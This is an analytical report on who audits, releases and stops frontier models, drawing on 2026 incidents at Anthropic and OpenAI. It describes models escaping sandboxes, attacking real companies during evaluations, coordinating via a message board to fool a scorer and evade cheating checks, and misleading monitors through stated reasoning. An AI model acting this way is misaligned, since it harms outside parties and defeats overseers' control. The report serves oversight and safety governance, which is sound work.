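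Evidence that a situation is real may change what a model says without changing what it does. When studying the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its attack and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

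In a different incident, Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real. Further evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, and the model acted against it in 69% of replays before the evidence was added and 67% after. A notice on the target system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Auditors would have learned little from a realistic test about what was wrong with Opus 4.7 unless they had also varied what the model was permitted to do.

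Auditors cannot safely rely on asking a model what it believes, because its answer may depend on who it expects to read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

The model's stated reasoning can mislead graders too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor the messages, actions and results without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. But in another model's incident, the chain of thought revealed the behaviour. Heron's auditors would therefore benefit from grading each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and reading those where the grades differ.

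### The warning that the audits missed

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, but the audits had missed how far the models would go. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

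In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Anthropic has since added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must hack a target to retrieve a secret, but the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Another gives the model ordinary technical tasks that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each of several models showed the behaviour the test was designed to detect.

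| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The only model that carried out the Hugging Face attack was a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which at least shows that the test can detect a model that would do so.

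The figures for the hacking exercise are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often models face an impossible task and unclear permission in real work. Mythos 5's poor result is partly to be expected, since Anthropic modelled the exercise on incidents that included that model's worst known failure. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as worse than its other production models across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often and no production model attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

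Anthropic is still extending its evaluations to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks, and several agents working together. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the Mythos 5.2 system card has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. Mythos 5 had done this in the summer.

Good scores on these additions will be hard to interpret. Anthropic now trains its models on tasks it has made impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure. This is probably good training, but the tasks closely resemble the new hacking exercise, which also has no permitted solution. A later model that does well on the exercise may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to recognise this kind of impossible task. Auditors would need a different kind of scenario to tell which.

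### Whether more separation would have helped

For the most part, greater separation would probably not have prevented the miss. The tests lacked the scenario because nobody had thought of it, and a team with a different manager but the same list of scenarios would have missed it too. Auditors with a different background might have done better. But all four incidents took place in evaluations that an outside partner had built, so bringing in outsiders was not enough to produce a warning.

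Giving auditors wider access to transcripts looks more promising. One of the incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and nobody noticed its transcript until August. At the time, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. The cyber evaluators wanted to know how capable the model was, but an alignment auditor could have used the same transcripts to learn how it behaved when a task went wrong. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from across the company and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, so reading on this scale is feasible. An auditor with the right and duty to read every team's transcripts might have caught the January case before Anthropic released Mythos 5.

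Separating auditing from training might have changed Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few early alignment tasks. The second left them out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic doubted the quality of the tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation between earlier runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake, and says it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

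A difference within the normal variation may still be real. Suppose one version of Heron misbehaves in 10% of situations and another in 14%, and the auditors run each on 200 scenarios. A conventional significance test would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 1,000 scenarios for each version.

Auditors who were not responsible for the product's usability would have had more reason to ask for those extra runs and to treat the small decline as unresolved until they had the results. They might still have chosen the wrong version, because the company had not yet built its test for biased reasoning. Asking for more runs would also have achieved little unless somebody had the authority to delay the release until the runs were finished.

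## Deciding who may release, pause or stop a model

Suppose one result worries Heron's auditors and they want two more weeks before the launch. They need to reach someone who can move the date. If Heron breaks out of its sandbox at three in the morning, whoever answers the pager has to act.

Developers plan release decisions, and the model stays unreleased while people write reports and senior staff read and debate them. In an emergency, the model keeps acting until somebody intervenes, so taking time for discussion is risky. A developer that requires its chief executive's approval for both releases and emergency stops will stop runs too slowly, and one that leaves both to the engineer on duty will release models too readily. Less urgent pauses, such as holding back a training run or shelving a finished model, leave time for reports and usually belong with the people who decide on releases.

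### From an evaluation report to a decision at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first compiles a Capabilities Report with the results of its automated tests. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence as well as the scores.

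If Heron had crossed a threshold, its developer would next have written a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could contribute to severe harm, which safeguard addresses each route to harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence, or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Leadership can also decide without the advisers' recommendation, so the advisers cannot block a launch by withholding it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, although a reversal after release cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

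The advisers depend on the leadership they advise, which appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Rotation brings in fresh judgement, but it also lets leadership decline to reappoint an adviser who opposed a launch. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025 and effectively ran all of the company's safety governance. Agarwal left in July 2026, a few weeks before the decisions on Astra, and OpenAI's account of 18 August does not name a chair.

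The board committee is now more clearly separate from management. Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it oversees, was one of its original members, but by September 2024 he had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. However, the committee may now hear of a disagreement later than before. Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, the advisory group sent its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports, but the committee has to know about an issue before it can ask for a report on it.

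The framework leaves the decision-maker a lot of room. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not define how sure anyone has to be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, argues that without a stated level of assurance the document isn't much of a commitment. Heron's advisers and chief executive could agree that there was a 5% chance the safeguards would fail and still disagree about whether the framework allowed the release.

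OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but the same leadership that wants to release OpenAI's model would decide whether they are met.

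On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations in the safety reviews between stages of a model's life cycle "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions, since many internal steps would not have counted as deployments before, but it leaves unclear which decisions reach the group.

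### Decision rights at other developers

Anthropic used to have its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model could go ahead, under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before acting on a decision to deploy, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the evidence and the feedback they had received. This appears to have given the officer a veto, which OpenAI's advisers lack. An officer with a veto has more influence than a committee that can only recommend, provided the chief executive cannot easily replace the officer.

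Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now gives its reasons for continuing development and deployment in its risk reports. As of October 2026, Anthropic promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to extend its strongest current protections to more uses if it determines that a model could help expert-backed teams cause a biological or chemical catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The Roadmap does not specify who would make that determination. The 2024 rule is therefore a guide to how Anthropic has thought about the decision, but only weak evidence of who makes it now.

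Google DeepMind relies on committees to make these decisions. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. A model that had reached such a level could go on general release only after the appropriate body accepted its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the release was safe enough. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A single executive will find it harder to override a committee than an adviser, but it is also harder to identify who was responsible when a committee decides badly.

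Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework describes a leadership team that receives a risk assessment and can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Approval is unusually final when Meta lets people download a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. xAI's risk management framework, also from 2025, refers to "risk owners" who are responsible for dealing with identified risks, though this responsibility does not necessarily include the power to delay a launch.

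In the table, a dash means that the documents described above do not name anyone. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; its safety committee can review | Scope of testing, capability results, reasons for the decision, and safeguards for models at High or above |
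| Anthropic (decision rule of 2024) | — | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — | System cards, risk reports and a redacted Roadmap (2026) |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | — | Internal councils | — | Model cards |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | — | — |
| xAI (2025) | — | — | — | Model cards |

The way a company writes its thresholds also affects who controls the release decision. In its comparison of safety policies, METR found that nine companies had capability thresholds and that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most. If Heron must score below 20% on a named test before release, the person who signs the release has little discretion. The people who chose the test and the figure made most of the decision, perhaps a year earlier and without knowing what kind of model they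 would be judging. A threshold in words, like OpenAI's, leaves the decision to the people who see the evidence, but they are also under pressure to launch.

### Stopping a run in an emergency

Under a rule OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after a highest-priority alarm to establish conclusively that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags a concern, even if everyone followed the procedure.

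The important part is the burden of proof. The staff do not need to show that Heron has broken out, only to fail to show that it hasn't. Some simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of a pause and L the loss that the pause would prevent if the alarm were real. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If, for example, a pause would waste $200,000 of computing time and an uninterrupted breach would cost $20 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 1%. Even an engineer who is 98% sure that the alarm is false should therefore pause the run. Someone who has to justify every lost hour of training to a manager will probably demand much stronger evidence, so the developer needs to write the rule down in advance.

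Suppose three teams share the duty, each has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a real alarm, and they judge independently. If all three must agree to a pause, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If any one of them can order a pause, a real breach continues only when all three are wrong, which happens once in a thousand cases. The real advantage would be smaller, because teams looking at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Still, it is probably better to let any team stop a run alone and to require all three to agree before it continues. This will cause more needless pauses, but they seem worth accepting given the 27% chance of blocking a needed pause under the other rule.

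A replay and a real incident suggest that an hour can be fast enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face incident through its new safeguards. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the real incident, in September, the system raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Those timings show quick detection and review, but not how long the responder took to stop the run. Any procedure that waits for a person would also fail if a model could do serious damage within ten minutes of leaving its sandbox.

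OpenAI has since built a central service, Control Room, that lets a researcher or a monitoring system cut off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This removes most of the delay between the decision to cut off access and the cutoff itself, but it doesn't speed up the decision.

People also need to practise using such powers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers write down the intended response to defined scenarios, agree how to score an incident's severity, and run drills. It also covers near-misses, which could have become incidents but did not. In April 2025, OpenAI had given drills lower priority in its framework and turned to continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Red-teaming can show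 that Heron is able to cross a boundary, but a drill would show whether the three people who get paged know which of them may stop the run, whether they have the necessary access, and what happens when one of them can't be reached.

Restarting a run is a different decision from stopping it, because nothing is escaping any longer and there is time to find the cause and check the repair. The three agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before a developer starts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the rule as starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied. For Heron, this would mean that an engineer on call could stop a run but not restart it. Without this restriction, a team under pressure could pause for five minutes, decide that all was well and carry on.

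### OpenAI's decisions from August to November 2026

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting that work resume. OpenAI has also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The company announced these as its own decisions and did not name the people who made them.

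On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. At that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met OpenAI's new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to the more secure systems. Whether this partial halt complied with the framework depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing Critical standard. They arguably do, since OpenAI described them as its strictest and had written them for this model. If so,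 however, the company wrote the standard after it needed it, and the people who wanted to continue the work had a say in its content.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning came in the same period, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August while the company did smaller ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, publicly explained the failure behind these measures: monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what that model could do. Pachocki may well have taken part in the decision to pause, but his public explanation is not evidence that he made it.

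On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical and announced that it would release the model soon. *Path to Astra* described a plan to give the advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before extending them to other defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported this limit on access. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

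The Critical rating therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. This fits the framework's general principle that a Critical model may proceed once its safeguards are sufficient. It is harder to reconcile with the rule's emphasis on halting, because OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework but does not appear to have published a new version before Astra came out. Under the 2025 text, the decision to release belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Neither announcement identifies who made the decision or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Publishing the advisers' approval would have strengthened OpenAI's case, and the public would have had a strong reason to know if they objected.

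On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that stops an AI model in 35 seconds"). The incident seems to have required someone to deal with one run within minutes, and someone with much wider authority to stop work on other models that had not escaped. The emergency rule covers only the first decision, and no public account names who ordered the wider pause.

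OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it described as a separate case, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, as head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal safety reasons for the decision, as thezvi relates. Altman made it sound more like an ordinary product decision, telling CNBC that it was in the "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users.

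Both descriptions can be accurate, since customers don't want an assistant that misleads them about what it has done. But the difference affects who has authority over the decision. The advisory group has a defined role when a release falls under the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't need to have one when a company drops a product because it isn't good enough, and a later executive could reverse that kind of decision for commercial reasons. The case is still the best evidence from these months that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, though it does not show that Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had disagreed.

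OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases on 28 September, the same day as the report about GPT-6.1. It was still working on a framework for safety cases, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make arguments about AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. CIOL and The Insider report that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

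A safety case requires the people who want to continue Heron's training to explain why that is safe, whereas otherwise training would continue until somebody found a reason to stop it. Readers can then challenge each step of the argument. For example, if the case claims that the sandbox will hold, a red-teamer who breaks out of it has refuted the case, and the approval should lapse.

The benefit depends on who approves the case. In nuclear power, the operator writes the argument and a regulator outside the company judges it. OpenAI writes its own cases and, as far as the public accounts show, approves them too. It has not said who the approvers are or whether they work for the people whose research jobs are awaiting approval. With so many jobs to cover, approval could also become routine, with researchers copying the previous case. Even so, a written argument leaves a record of who accepted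 which claim, which is missing from OpenAI's announcements of its pauses.

### What the law requires inside a company

European rules give the most detail on who should hold which responsibility. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

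Under that chapter, a company should divide responsibility for systemic risks, roughly large-scale harms from the most capable models, into four roles: overseeing the process, owning and managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can presume it has met the requirement if it assigns oversight to a board committee or similar independent body, and ownership to the executives who run activities such as research and product development. An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, should handle support and monitoring.

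This last condition bears on OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026. Mia Glaese runs both research and safety, so she could own the risks under the code but would not fit its description of the executive who monitors them. Jain reports to her and so is a doubtful fit as well. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else, and a company can meet the requirement in ways the code does not describe. But the condition is evidently meant to prevent what critics of the reorganisation feared, that an executive with a research schedule to keep would also judge whether the research was safe.

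California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding but less specific about who makes these decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures this happens. A developer could satisfy these provisions by describing a committee without naming its members.

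New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring a responsible person. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so companies would need to check whether the amended text keeps that clause. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even if the clause remains, a compliance officer can make sure that the developer follows its protocol without having any say over a launch.

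OpenAI responded to the European and Californian rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework that the European code requires. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and would include practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

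The two documents apply at very different levels of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If Heron could help someone cause an accident that killed 200 people, only the Frontier Governance Framework would cover it. But OpenAI's best-known procedure, in which the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, belongs to the Preparedness Framework. A developer with two such documents needs to give somebody the authority to delay a release for a risk that only the legal document covers.

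The split also affects what a court could enforce. TensorFeed reads the governance framework as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety practice. If that is right, the promise to halt development at Critical would be binding only if OpenAI repeated it in the governance framework, and leaders who departed from the Preparedness Framework would damage their reputation but might face no legal consequences.

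None of these three laws and codes gives a regulator the power to order an emergency stop. In November 2026, politicians in California and Congress proposed three measures that would allow emergency shutdowns, but none had become law by 23 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, while the hard part is knowing what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The same objection applies inside a company. At least when only the developer runs the model, a state official would also depend on the developer's engineers to report the danger and carry out the order.

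OpenAI has asked for shared rules on planned pauses. In a post with Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, the company proposed that every developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It said its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is a good argument for common rules, because a chief executive who alone decides whether to wait also has to answer for the customers lost while waiting. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

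## Tracing responsibility in the incidents of 2026

A rule about who may stop a model helps only if someone notices a problem and tells the person who can act. In three cases that became public in the summer of 2026, noticing and reporting the problem took weeks or months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude models attacked real systems during exercises that should have been simulated, and Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Tracing responsibility in each case requires establishing which function ran the activity, which function owned the missing safeguard, who noticed the problem and after how long, and whose duties changed afterwards.

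### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July incident occurred during a safety evaluation in which OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that protect its commercial products, as is usual in capability tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

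OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, reached the internet and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they went to great lengths to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

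According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour began during training in May, when agents given tasks that depended on files they could not reach started leaving requests for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI's staff then had several chances to see that the signs were connected.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
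| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
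| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the runs, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

How long OpenAI took to notice depends on the starting point. It made the connection nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the on-call staff let the run continue, and about 55 days after the first internal sighting. By then, Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access, on 13 July. The alert of 19 July was partly luck, because it concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

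The events of 27 June are the hardest to excuse. According to OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know. This information seems to have been lost within incident response, whereas the May sighting was lost between teams.

At least two safeguards were missing. The research infrastructure did not contain the agents, and OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused on employees' use of coding agents and did not cover much of the research work. OpenAI does not say which team was responsible for either safeguard. It says the protections on its commercial products would have flagged the attack, so the evaluators had switched off one set of protections and were relying on another that proved too weak.

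The investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research cannot establish who was responsible. They spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why, but the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The timeline of who noticed what therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's account. The investigators also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

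Afterwards, OpenAI set out to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure is meant to specify who responds, who may stop or restart a run, which signs staff must escalate, and who decides when to notify outsiders. OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations. In August much of this was still planned, and the report did not name an executive responsible for the work.

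### Claude models in a partner's test environment

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, the earliest in April. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. Each took place in a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional organisation. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside partner had built all the tests.

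The harm varied between incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it found no way to abort its task.

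The safety evaluation function was again running the activity, but Anthropic and its partner shared responsibility for the missing safeguards. The partner was responsible for configuring the test environment, and Anthropic could monitor what its models did there. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because the internet access had been left open in someone else's environment. That explanation is fair for the network access but too narrow for the incidents as a whole, because Anthropic had supplied models without their cyber safeguards, relied largely on one layer of defence, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

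In the same post, Anthropic admitted that its large security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. A shortage of staff therefore does not fully explain the gap, although outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic ever planned to protect evaluations.

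A small sample would have given Anthropic little chance of catching the attacks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all involved a kind of traffic of which it monitored only 0.2%. Suppose a monitor samples individual requests at that rate, and 50 requests in a run are plainly harmful. The chance that it sees at least one of them is

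1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Even if each run had included 50 harmful requests, the chance of sampling at least one of the 350 would have been only about 50%, and someone would still have had to act on the result.

Nobody at Anthropic stopped the attacks while they were happening, although each run involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, removed the package within an hour. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It found the April case about three months after it happened and the January case after about seven months.

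Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asked these partners to state the limits as instructions, because "you should not access the internet" remains clear even if the connection is open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false. During the test, the partner's monitor should end any run that exceeds its scope.

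These practices give the partner clear duties. But the partner both runs the test and watches it, and Anthropic's post does not specify who at Anthropic will check that partners follow the practices. Anthropic also applies these practices to its own tests.

### Casar's questions to Anthropic

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a letter to Anthropic about the incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up of 2 September, which he alone signed, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs that the first letter requested and, by his count, had not fully answered most of its questions.

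Several of his questions were about responsibility. He asked what rules determined when staff had to tell senior managers, the government or the affected companies about an incident. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's account does not name the partner.

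Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a reasonable inference, since the search began only after OpenAI's announcement. His complaint about secrecy is also strong, because without the logs outsiders could not test Anthropic's assurance to him that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the behaviour.

He demanded full answers by 15 September. Anthropic's alignment assessment, published on 9 September, provided some of them, though Anthropic did not present it as a reply to him. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and its experimental results, described how the model had looked for money to pay for a phone number, and disclosed the fourth incident. It also reported that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. This result is more informative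 than the bare assurance, although Anthropic ran the test itself.

The assessment also corrected the company's first explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that the internet was simulated. It now attributes those statements to biased reasoning and regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

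The third case concerns contractors who provide human feedback by talking to Claude and rating its answers. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed this in its Risk Report of 14 August. The article and ai.rud.is both give figures of roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A conversation may include several exchanges, so the headline's figure of 133 million chats probably overstates the number of conversations.

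The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. The remaining protection was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic left to outside vendors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known chemical or biological weapons, a less demanding threat than the novel weapons covered by CB-2. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

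A person responsible for the classifiers on this route might have noticed that no flags were coming in. Claude Sonnet 5 later searched the affected conversations for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 109 a month. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but so many people used the platforms, including red-teamers who deliberately asked for dangerous material, that a month with no flags should have looked wrong.

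Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

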